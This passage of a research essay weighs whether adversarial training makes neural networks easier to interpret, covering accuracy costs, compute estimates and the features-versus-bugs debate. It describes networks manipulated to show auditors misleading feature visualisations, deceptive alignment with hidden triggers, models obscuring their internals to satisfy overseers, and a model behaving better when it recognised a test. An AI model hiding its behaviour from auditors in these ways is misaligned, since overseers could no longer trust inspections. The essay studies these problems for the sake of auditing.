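An auditor may also trust a misleading picture because it is clear. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that feature synthesis can produce a recognisable picture unrelated to what a unit does on real photographs. The researchers added a few units to Inception-V1, a standard image classifier, including one that had learned to distinguish photographs from the inputs that arise during synthesis. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its synthesised picture showed a donut, or even the Mona Lisa.

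When Geirhos and colleagues manipulated the feature visualisations of every unit in a network's last layer, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 look nearly identical without changing its accuracy. They conclude that a regulator, or anyone else who did not train the model, cannot rely on feature visualisation to audit it.

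Adversarial training would not necessarily prevent a network from treating an auditor's synthesized images differently from real photographs. It makes the network's responses stable under small changes to photographs, but synthesis usually starts from noise, which is much further from any photograph than the changes used in training. Passing every robustness test near real photographs therefore would not rule out this behavior.

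Geirhos and colleagues accept that such sabotage may rarely be plausible, and were more concerned with whether something similar happens in networks that nobody has tampered with. They compared how Inception-V1 processes a photograph of, for example, a cat with how it processes the synthesised picture for "cat". In every layer, they measured how similar the activations were, on a scale where two photographs of the same category score 1 and two photographs of different categories score 0. The synthesised picture scored about 0 over the first two-thirds of the layers, and its score rose only in the last third.

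Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such picture can reveal. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1 and an inspector knows exactly which image produces the 1 and which produces the 0. The inspector can guess 0.5 for any other image and never be off by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, no other way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error.

The limit is slightly weaker if the inspector knows that the activation can't change quickly. Let L be the most the activation can change when the image changes by an ℓ2 distance of 1. If L is known and small enough, an inspector can tell whether the activation for a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This part of the theory favours robust networks, because adversarial training makes a network's response change more slowly.

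However, the guarantee covers very different images only if L is very small. If L is 0.1, the activation is guaranteed to stay above 0.5 only for images less than 5 units from the image that maximizes it. With pixel values between 0 and 1, two unrelated photographs of the usual size are typically more than 100 units apart, so L would have to be below about 0.005 for the guarantee to reach from one to the other. Adversarial training with a budget of 3.0 does not establish such a bound. It encourages steadiness near the training images. Engstrom and colleagues found that this effect extended well beyond the budget, but they measured it on particular images and did not prove that it holds everywhere.

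The experimental evidence for robust networks is somewhat better than the theory. In Zimmermann's study, synthesised pictures from the robust ResNet-50 helped people predict the network's response to real photographs better than pictures from the standard one did, which would be unlikely if the pictures were unrelated to the network's normal behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues compared, layer by layer, how a standard network processes synthesised pictures and photographs. Repeating this on the robust and standard ResNet-50 networks that Engstrom and colleagues released would take little compute and would show whether adversarial training makes the processing more similar. A poor score would be a strong reason to distrust the clear pictures, but Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient, so a good score would not prove the pictures right.

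They recommend using synthesised pictures to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. This works well with a robust copy, because the auditor can test the hypotheses on the deployed model. If the copy's picture for "cicada" contains a fork, the auditor can add forks to a few hundred ordinary photographs and count how often the deployed model answers "cicada".

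## What does it cost, and could it be done to a frontier model?

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate and takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. Researchers have measured both effects in detail for image classifiers and less thoroughly for language models. Whether it would be practical for a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, depends mostly on how much adversarial training it takes to make a large model easier to interpret.

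### How much accuracy does each budget cost?

Engstrom and colleagues got their clear pictures from networks trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0. For *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues trained ResNets on the full ImageNet at nine budgets up to 5. The table gives top-1 clean accuracy for some of these networks. The last two listed are ResNet-50s with layers two and four times as wide.

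| Network | Standard | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 67.4% | 65.5% | 62.3% | 53.1% | 45.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 74.1% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 62.8% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50, 2× width | 77.0% | 76.2% | 75.1% | 73.4% | 66.9% | 60.9% |
| ResNet-50, 4× width | 77.9% | 77.1% | 76.5% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 65.2% |

At a budget of 3.0, ResNet-50 loses 13 points of accuracy. At 0.5 it loses less than 3, and at 0.05 or below it loses almost nothing. Larger networks lose less. ResNet-18 loses almost 17 points at a budget of 3.0, and the widest network loses about 8. The loss also depends on the training recipe. ResNet-18 lost 2 points in one version of Dong and colleagues' experiment and 12 in the other.

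It is unclear how small a budget would still improve the pictures. Salman and colleagues released all of these networks, so researchers could repeat Zimmermann's test at each budget. In that test, people use synthesised images to predict what activates a unit. If a budget of 0.5 were enough to improve their predictions, the loss of accuracy would be minor.

### Is the loss unavoidable?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and prove it for an artificial task in which the correct answer is always +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the correct answer 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 when the answer is +1 or −0.03 when it is −1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but averaging all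 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average has the right sign more than 99% of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the weak ones from an average of 0.03 to −0.03, so they all point to the wrong answer. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 barely affects it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

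A classifier that is more than 95% accurate on ordinary inputs has to do worse under attack. Suppose it is right on 99% of ordinary inputs. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, so the classifier can get at most a fifth of those wrong. When the two kinds of feature conflict, it must therefore follow the weak ones at least 80% of the time. But the attacker can create the same conflict in the other 95% of cases, where following the weak features gives the wrong answer. The classifier's accuracy under attack is then at most 20% of 95%, or 19%. If its accuracy on ordinary inputs is 96%, the limit is 76%.

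More data wouldn't resolve the conflict between robustness and accuracy, because it comes from the task itself. The robust classifier is much easier to understand here, since it uses one feature instead of 10,000. But it ignores the evidence that makes the other classifier more accurate, so studying it would teach an inspector nothing about how the accurate one works.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that this is a poor model of image classification, where the trade-off is "not intrinsic". If images from different categories are always more than twice the budget apart, some classifier can be right on every image and stay right under every permitted change. By this argument, a classifier could be both accurate and robust on standard benchmark datasets, but current training methods fail to find it. However, the theorem requires this separation for every image that could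 occur, and the paper measured it only for images in the datasets.

Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images may still have a ceiling below 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people some of the attacked images that fooled their best classifier. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels, so even people would score only about 90%. The study was small, but it suggests that the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 is large enough to change what some pictures show. A network trained at that budget therefore has to learn some labels that people would disagree with.

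### Does a clearer gradient cost more accuracy?

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, measured this directly. They trained small CIFAR-10 classifiers with a range of budgets and used each classifier's loss gradient to rank the pixels of every image by importance. They then replaced the top-ranked pixels with a constant value, trained a new network on the altered images and recorded its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall further than when random pixels are replaced. In a second test, they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels. With a good ranking, accuracy should then fall less than when random pixels are replaced.

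Larger budgets generally produced better rankings but lower clean accuracy. The one exception was the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained networks in the second test. Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients got worse beyond a certain budget, but they measured how natural the gradients looked, whereas Kim and colleagues tested whether the highlighted pixels carried information about the category.

The newly trained network may rely on different pixels from the original, which weakens this test. The standard classifier was also weak, with a clean accuracy of only 73.6%. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gave better rankings than the gradient alone, which is a more useful result for a developer. This multiplication doesn't reduce accuracy, so a better tool may provide some of the benefit of a larger perturbation budget.

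### How accurate are the best robust models now?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with standard ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a weaker attack. The best ImageNet classifier has 78.8% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% under attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4.

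Robust ImageNet classifiers still scored 8.5 points lower on average than standard networks with the same architecture. Only two robust networks in the whole collection outscored their standard counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. For some ImageNet architectures, Bunzel took the standard scores from an older training recipe, so the true gap may be larger. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

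Better training can improve accuracy on clean images and under attack at the same time. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists two robust ImageNet classifiers, both Swin-B models with 87.8 million parameters. The 2022 model scores 75.3% on clean images and 38.8% under AutoAttack, and the 2024 model scores 79.1% and 53.1%. These scores come from only 1,000 images, but the difference under attack is far too large to be chance.

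### Why does an attack multiply the computation?

For each example, ordinary training takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Adversarial training adds another forward and backward pass for every attack step, because each step needs a new gradient. With k attack steps, each weight update takes k + 1 pairs of passes instead of one.

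Salman and colleagues trained for 90 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, using three attack steps. A standard network needs 90 × 1.28 million, or about 115 million, pairs of forward and backward passes. A robust one needs four times as many, about 461 million, because each attack step adds another pair for every image. With ten steps the factor would be 11, though Bartoldson and colleagues put it at 9. The difference probably arises because the attacker needs gradients only for the input, which saves part of the work of each backward pass.

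One way to reduce this computation is to use each backward pass to get the gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so the program can update the perturbation and the network together. It repeats each batch a few times and makes fewer passes over the data to compensate, so the total computation is close to that of ordinary training. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) used this "free" method, with four repeats, to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 5. The network reached 59.1% accuracy on clean images and about 27% under a 20-step attack. Salman and colleagues' three-step ResNet-50s reached 63.9% on clean images at an ℓ∞ budget of 4 and 54.5% at 8, so the free method probably loses a few extra points of accuracy.

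Saving computation matters more for language models, because searching for hostile text is very slow. Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2, the earlier method that trained on such text, needed 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes to produce one adversarial example, while their embedding attack needs 10 of each. On a 7-billion-parameter model, one weight update took 26 minutes with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the embedding attack, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

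They also tried replacing the ten attack steps with a single step as long as the whole budget, which cut the attack's compute to a tenth. The resulting models resisted attacks about as well as those trained with ten steps but were slightly less useful. Repeating the training without the attack did not improve robustness, so the improvement came from the attack.

This one-step shortcut left the GPT-2 that Elimadi trained from scratch open to stronger attacks, so a developer should be careful with it. Xhonneux and colleagues started from finished chat models and trained them briefly, which may be why one step was enough for them. Testing the resulting model against a multi-step attack takes little compute and would expose the problem.

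### What happens as models grow?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained image classifiers with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and fitted formulas that predict robustness from network size, data quantity and data quality. They used these formulas to design a larger run on 300 million images, which raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack from 71% to 74% and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

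Bartoldson and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that training a language model takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. By that rule, Llama 7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens, took about 4 × 10²² operations. A robust classifier that sorts tiny pictures into ten categories took about a fortieth of that. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern chips, and conclude that most of the improvement will have to come from better algorithms and architectures.

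But an inspector doesn't need a model to be as robust as a person. Salman and colleagues' accuracy figures and Srinivas and colleagues' gradients were both best at moderate budgets, so the most expensive part of this curve may not matter for interpretability.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models become robust just by getting larger. They trained models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters on classification tasks and attacked them with strings of text. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a model with about 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one 50 times smaller. Size alone therefore didn't reliably protect the models. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly reports that larger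 versions of Qwen 2.5, an open chat model, took more resources to attack but did not resist jailbreaks correspondingly better.

Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer examples in adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation, because each example takes more to process. The larger models were also often better at resisting kinds of attack they had not trained against. Howe and colleagues did not measure interpretability, but if it behaved like robustness, a frontier model might need relatively few adversarial examples to become easier to interpret.

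### From GPT-2 Small to a frontier model

The best evidence that adversarial training makes a language model easier to decompose comes from Elimadi's experiment on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. Abbas and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model but looked only at how it represents refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues left models with 70 billion parameters or more to future work because they lacked the compute.

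The leading developers do not publish the sizes of their models. Suppose one has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 Small, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, its original training took 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer had used Elimadi's recipe throughout, each batch would have needed 12 pairs of forward and backward passes instead of one, with ten for the attack steps, one for the clean loss and one for the loss under attack. Training would then have taken 7 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer seems unlikely to pay for twelve times as much computation to make a model easier to inspect.

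Elimadi instead continued training a finished model on a billion tokens. Doing the same to the trillion-parameter model would take about 7 × 10²² operations, which is clearly manageable at roughly 0.1% of the compute used to train it originally.

However, a billion tokens may not be enough for a model that size. It was about a tenth of the 9.9 billion tokens that Elimadi used in trying to train GPT-2 from scratch. If a larger model also needed a tenth of its original training data, that would be a trillion tokens, each with 12 pairs of passes, and the extra training would take 1.2 times as much compute as the original run. The estimate therefore ranges from 0.1% to 120% of the original training compute, depending on how many tokens a larger model would need, which nobody seems to have measured.

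Researchers could narrow this range with open models. The Pythia models that Howe and colleagues used come in ten sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public text. Researchers could continue training several of them with embedding attacks and record how many tokens it takes for SAE error and circuit size to improve. This would show whether larger models need more tokens, and whether larger language models lose less ability, as wider ResNets lose less accuracy.

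### What do developers do instead?

Developers routinely do red-team training, but with text prompts. The GPT-2 results came from perturbing embeddings, so they give little reason to expect red-team training to make a model easier to interpret.

Developers mostly inspect models that they trained for other purposes. For example, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report published with the model, describes an audit in which researchers suppressed internal features linked to recognising a test. The model then sometimes behaved worse, which suggests that ordinary testing had made it look slightly better than it was. OpenAI's guideline against showing graders the chain of thought protects the readability it already has, but does not train the model to be easier to read.

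### What else could the same effort buy?

A developer could instead spend the compute on SAEs for the standard model. Elimadi trained each SAE on 300 million tokens. This required only forward passes through the first eight of GPT-2's twelve blocks and training the SAE itself, which has about 15% as many weights as the model. By a rough count, each SAE took about 1% of the computation needed to make the robust model.

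For the cost of one robust GPT-2, a developer could train about a hundred SAEs on the standard GPT-2, or eight per layer. More or larger SAEs might match the robust model's small improvement in reconstruction error, and they would describe the deployed model. But they would not provide the smaller circuits at high faithfulness, which are the more distinctive result of adversarial training. They also would not solve the problem in the AuditBench experiments, where the auditor sometimes had the right features but failed to work out what they meant.

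Researchers at OpenAI took a more direct approach in 2025 by training small transformers with most of the weights forced to zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so a circuit has few connections to follow. For simple tasks, they recovered circuits small enough for a person to read, and many of the parts matched a recognisable concept.

Making the weights sparser made the models easier to interpret but less capable, though larger models offered a better trade-off. The researchers found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also reported early signs that the method could help explain existing dense models.

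Sparse training produces circuits that people can follow by hand, which adversarial training did not do for GPT-2. But a developer has to train a sparse model from the start, while adversarial training can begin with an existing model.

### Cheaper ways to use adversarial training

The lightest option is to fine-tune the deployed model briefly. Xhonneux and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional weights for 360 to 780 updates, which takes little compute. In their experiments on Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, larger budgets made the model more robust but less useful, and at one extreme it resisted attacks but was no longer useful. It is also uncertain whether such a small change would make the activations easier to read, since Elimadi updated every weight in GPT-2.

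Losing accuracy matters less in a robust copy than in a deployed model, because nobody uses the copy. But the copy needs its own SAEs, and studying it reveals little about abilities it has lost. A developer would probably do best to make two or three copies with different moderate perturbation budgets and check which abilities each one keeps before interpreting any of them.

Making one component robust may have the smallest drawbacks, and for image encoders it may even improve performance. Salman and colleagues froze ImageNet networks and trained a new last layer for each of twelve other image tasks. The robust networks did better than the standard ones on most tasks and about as well on the rest, although they were worse at ImageNet itself. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network scored 95.5% and the standard one 81.3%. On identifying aircraft models, the scores were 44.2% and 38.5%. The gap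 narrowed when the researchers retrained the whole network for each task, to 98.7% against 97.7% on CIFAR-10.

A developer who wants a more interpretable image encoder for a multimodal model might therefore lose little by choosing a robust one, at least if the encoder stays frozen. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* also reports that reusing a robust network is three times as fast as adversarial fine-tuning on the new task, with better clean accuracy but less robustness.

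The right budget for such a component depends on the task. Salman and colleagues got the best results with a budget of 3.0 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, but with budgets about ten times smaller on the other tasks. They suggest that telling apart similar things, such as aircraft models, depends on fine details that networks learn to ignore when trained with a large budget. For an encoder that reads small print or medical scans, the budget that preserves accuracy may be too small to make the features much clearer. A developer could check this with little effort by generating pictures from the released networks at each budget and asking people what the pictures show.

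## Are interpretability and robustness one engineering problem?

If interpretability and robustness were one problem, work on either would improve both, and the case for adversarial training as an aid to inspection would be stronger. Casper, who led the trojan benchmark and early experiments with latent adversarial training (LAT), has argued at length that the two are one problem. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, he called the study of interpretability and the study of adversarial attacks "inextricably connected".

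### The case for a single problem

Casper gives four reasons. Robust networks tend to be easier to interpret, and more interpretable networks tend to be more robust. Interpretability tools help people design attacks. Attacks can serve as interpretability tools. Finally, he thinks LAT and reverse-engineering a model's mechanisms are the two approaches best suited to faults that very few test inputs reveal. His main example is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well throughout testing but has a trigger that makes it behave badly later.

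*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, had already collected much of the evidence. Besides the clearer pictures from robust classifiers, it cites findings that robust networks are better for generating images, resemble human vision more closely and are easier to summarise as a graph of concepts. Casper co-wrote the survey, so it does not independently support his view.

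An attack can show that someone has interpreted a network correctly. For example, if an interpretability tool correctly suggests that one neuron responds to both cats and cars, pasting a car's headlight into a photograph might push the network toward "cat". Räuker and colleagues regard such attacks as a rigorous test of a tool, because they fail if the interpretation is wrong.

Attacks can also teach people about a model. Filan gives the example of researchers who trained a program to beat the best Go-playing models. A beginner could beat this program after a day or two of lessons, but a decent player can study its games and copy the strategy it uses to defeat those models.

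These are good reasons for the two fields to share methods, but they don't require making a model robust. The Go attack worked on a model that its developers had not hardened against it. Casper also notes that adversarial patches, which around 2017 looked like strange high-frequency patterns, became easier to describe once attackers made them with image generators, which required no change to the networks under attack.

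### Does safe training need both?

To support his last reason, Casper cites Hubinger's (2020) *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, which compares the plans and considers how developers could make sure that a system is pursuing the objective they trained it on. Casper observes that all eleven plans rely on interpretability tools or on a method called relaxed adversarial training. Five include relaxed adversarial training by name, and the other six use what Hubinger calls transparency tools.

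In relaxed adversarial training, an overseer estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and training lowers that estimate along with the ordinary loss. In several of the plans, the overseer is a person assisted by a copy of the model. The overseer can make this estimate without finding a specific input that causes a catastrophe. Räuker and colleagues explain that interpretability tools could instead identify kinds of inputs, or internal states, for which the model would fail. LAT is a related but more automatic method that uses gradient search to look for dangerous internal states.

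Hubinger compares relaxed adversarial training with inspecting the model only from time to time. By the time of an inspection, the model may already be deceptive and hiding it. Relaxed adversarial training could steer the model away from deception before it begins, but the model might also learn to satisfy the overseer without becoming safe, by making its internals harder to read. Hubinger therefore leaves open whether the method would make models more or less transparent. The proposal to make models robust for inspection depends on a similar question, which the paper that Casper cites does not answer.

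The list is also Hubinger's own selection. He says that it leaves out other plans and that supporters of the listed plans might describe them differently. It shows which methods seemed important to him in 2020, but it does not rule out others. In AuditBench, for example, the best tool neither read the models' internals nor involved adversarial training. However, the AuditBench models did not hide their behaviour behind a secret trigger, so they were easier cases than the ones Casper has in mind.

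### Are adversarial examples features or bugs?

Whether a standard network can ever be fully readable depends partly on why small perturbations fool it. The attacker may be exploiting flaws in the network that have nothing to do with the task, or changing real evidence that people don't notice.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue for the second explanation. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish

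$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

where ρ and γ are positive numbers and Δ is the set of permitted perturbations. For example, suppose the shape of an animal's ears gives an average of 0.8 for the first quantity and an attacker can lower it by 0.1. The average stays at 0.7, so the ears are robustly useful. A faint fur texture might have an average of 0.4 that the attacker can lower by 1.0. It helps on ordinary pictures, but under attack its average is −0.6, so it points to the wrong answer.

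In their main experiment, they train a network on pictures that look mislabelled. For example, they take a photograph of a dog, add a small perturbation that makes a standard classifier classify it as a cat, and label the result "cat", although a person still sees a dog. They do this for the whole training set, train a new network on it from scratch, and test that network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

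| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered photographs, target category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered photographs, each category always changed to the same other one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns from what people can see will call ordinary dogs cats and get nearly every test photograph wrong. The network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats. It did so even though the visible content of the training images predicted their labels perfectly.

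The random version is easier to explain away, because an attack might also add faint traces of a cat that a person could in principle recognise. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such robust cues account for at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88%. His estimate leaves most of the accuracy unexplained, though the true share could be higher. Ilyas and colleagues argue that in the version with fixed labels, a network relying on visible cues would mostly learn the wrong labels.

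They also ran the reverse experiment. Starting from an unrelated photograph, they changed the pixels until a robust network's last layer responded as it did to, for example, a picture of a frog, and labelled the result "frog". A new network given only ordinary training on such images resisted attacks fairly well, even if its architecture differed from the robust one's. A developer could therefore make a robust copy by filtering the training data instead of attacking the copy at every training step, though someone still has to train the first robust network. They did not check whether the copy was easier to interpret.

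### The evidence for bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that attacks can also exploit flaws that belong to a single network. He trained ten extra ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and searched for perturbations that would fool the target network but leave the ten others correct:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(f,\,x+\delta,\,y_{\text{wrong}}\big)+\mathbb{E}_i\Big[L\big(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,y\big)\Big]$$

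Here f is the target, the fᵢ are the other classifiers and y_wrong is the answer the attacker wants. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, these perturbations fooled the target 98.6% of the time. Against a freshly trained network, they succeeded 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks.

Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with mislabelled pictures. A network trained on ordinary attacks of this size scored 23.7% on the original test set, but one trained on the new attacks scored 2.5%, worse than guessing. The second network had learned to associate what the pictures showed with the shifted labels, so the perturbations seem to have contained nothing useful for it to learn.

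Nakkiran also built a task in which a network becomes fragile even though a robust classifier exists. The network must tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But after he trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, a change of 0.01 could flip its answer on almost any test image. Stopping after one pass over the data gave a robust network. Longer training made the network fit the wrong labels too, so its output changed abruptly between very similar images.

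A disagreement about definitions affects what an inspector should expect. Nakkiran objects that every robust feature has a non-robust twin that agrees with it on all real data. In the earlier two-pixel example, 3x₁ − x₂ is such a twin of x₁ + x₂, because it equals (x₁ + x₂) + 2(x₁ − x₂) and the last term is zero on every real image. If both pixels are 0.1 in one category and −0.1 in the other, both classifiers output 0.2 for the first category and −0.2 for the second. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 can then flip the answer of 3x₁ − x₂ but not that of x₁ + x₂.

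The feature 3x₁ − x₂ is useful and non-robust by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, but a person could understand it as a careless way of measuring brightness. If most non-robust features were like this, adversarial training would clean up a network's calculations without removing any information, and a robust copy would be a good guide to the original. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such cases, but argue that these cannot explain their experiment, because if they did, a network trained on the mislabelled pictures would have learned nothing that worked on ordinary ones.

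The two sets of results are compatible. Nakkiran concludes that both kinds of adversarial example exist and that the usual attack finds features. Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that Nakkiran's examples support their account because a new network learns nothing from the perturbations that fail to fool other networks.

### Can people fully read a standard network?

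Casper concludes from this evidence and several other results that adversarial examples are mostly features. Bugs like Nakkiran's exist, but an attacker has to look for them deliberately. If Casper is right, a standard image classifier gets part of its accuracy from patterns that look like coloured noise to a person. Casper therefore thinks that people may never fully understand such a network through concepts they find intuitive.

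Ilyas and colleagues similarly conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. On this view, the rules people add to feature synthesis to get natural-looking pictures hide some of what the network uses.

Filan objected that a mathematical pattern can look random until a theorem explains it, and that the same might happen with non-robust features. Casper agreed that this was possible, but his claim is about what people can look at and easily describe in words. An explanation could instead refer to specific perturbations and their effects, though he expects producing such explanations would take a lot of automation.

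This weakens the pessimistic conclusion considerably. An auditor can discover that a classifier depends on a texture without finding the texture intuitive. In the earlier example of chest X-rays from a faulty machine, the auditor would only need to learn that a faint regular pattern raises the probability of "pneumonia" and that one hospital's scans contain it. A program could find and test that pattern even if the auditor could not see it in a scan.

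The evidence also comes almost entirely from images. Words already mean something to people, so a language model may have fewer predictive features that nobody can describe than an image model does. But it could still rely on statistical patterns spread thinly over many words, and none of these experiments tested for that.

### Superposition as a third answer

*Toy Models of Superposition* offers a more hopeful explanation, which is that attacks may work because features overlap inside the network. If so, each feature might make sense to a person once separated from the others, and a good enough sparse autoencoder could make a standard network readable without adversarial training. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* presents overlap as an alternative to explanations based on flaws in the decision boundary or non-robust input features. Gorton and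 Lewis suggest that overlap may even be the main cause of adversarial examples.

Casper was sceptical of this account in 2023 because the toy experiment had found only a correlation. A network that learns more features might be easier to attack simply because the attacker has more features to exploit. He also objected to the measure of superposition, which adds up the squared weights and divides by the number of neurons. In many networks, doubling a layer's weights would quadruple the measure without changing any answer. A commenter replied that the toy network uses the same weights to compress its input and to restore it, so their size matters there, and Casper accepted this.

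Casper's main objection concerned the shape of networks. Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters. Casper expected narrow layers to have more superposition, so the theory seemed to predict the opposite. Xander Davies saw no reason why narrower layers would have more, since he would expect two networks with the same learned features and number of neurons to have similar amounts of superposition. Casper replied that a thin layer must hold more information per neuron than a wide one to carry the same total.

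The answer depends on whether each layer has to represent every feature. Suppose one network has two layers of 500 neurons and another has 50 layers of 100. Both have 500,000 weights, counting 500 × 500 for each wide layer and 100 × 100 for each narrow one. If both use the same 2,000 features and every layer has to represent all of them, the wide network has 4 features per neuron and the narrow one has 20. But if each feature needs only one layer, the wide network has 2 features per neuron and the narrow one has 0.4, because the narrow network has five times as many neurons.

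The finding about network shape therefore counts against the theory only if layers mostly carry the same features. Real networks probably fall between the two cases, and researchers would have to measure superposition in both kinds of network to settle the question.

Stevinson's later experiments partly address the objection about correlation by showing that attacks on small networks exploited the overlaps. But the evidence from full-sized classifiers is still indirect.

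The theories may also describe different parts of one process. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* lists five, including superposition, non-robust features and insufficient regularisation, and notes that more than one could be true. For example, a texture could be useful to the model, invisible to people and stored in a direction that overlaps with those of other features. An SAE might separate the texture from the other features, but people would still find it hard to describe.

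### Does making a network easier to read make it robust?

If interpretability and robustness are one engineering problem, improving interpretability should also improve robustness. Much of the evidence that it does comes from work that penalises the input gradient. Räuker and colleagues cite eleven papers that used this penalty to make networks harder to fool, and related work found that it also makes attribution maps clearer.

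But the penalty would improve robustness even if nobody found the result easier to read. For a small attack with an ℓ2 budget ε, the loss rises by roughly

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)-L(x)\;\approx\;\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x)\rVert_2$$

If the gradient has a length of 4 and the budget is 0.1, the attacker can raise the loss by about 0.4. Halving the gradient's length halves that increase. The penalty therefore reduces the quantity that makes the attack work, and clearer maps could be a side effect. Gabrielli's mixed results for text also suggest this.

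A better test would make a network's features easier to separate without directly limiting its sensitivity. One candidate is lateral inhibition, in which neurons in a layer suppress one another so that fewer are active at once. Räuker and colleagues cite one study in which it improved both interpretability and robustness. Casper told Filan that softmax linear units, an activation function designed to reduce superposition in language models, work this way. Researchers could train two classifiers that differ only in their activation function, check that one has less superposition, and compare their accuracy under a multi-step attack.

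OpenAI's sparse transformers have readable circuits without adversarial training, so they would allow a similar test for language models. If legibility itself brings robustness, an embedding attack of the same relative size should raise the loss of a sparse transformer less than that of a dense one with similar clean performance. Finding no such difference would count against a general link, but a positive result would be harder to interpret, because sparsity also removes connections through which an attack could spread.

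Sparsity can make one part of a network easier to interpret without doing the same for another. Räuker and colleagues report that sparse weights make the connections between neurons simpler to analyse, but that a study of pruned networks found the individual neurons no easier to interpret. Anyone who claims that robustness and interpretability rise together has to specify which part of the network they mean.

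### The case for treating them separately

Robustness and interpretability may improve together because both are effects of regularisation, meaning any part of training that discourages a network from fitting its data in needlessly complicated ways. Casper acknowledges that someone who thinks adversarial examples are bugs could explain the link this way, and he considers the link inconclusive as evidence for or against that view. In Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, stopping training early was enough to produce a robust network, which shows how regularisation might improve robustness.

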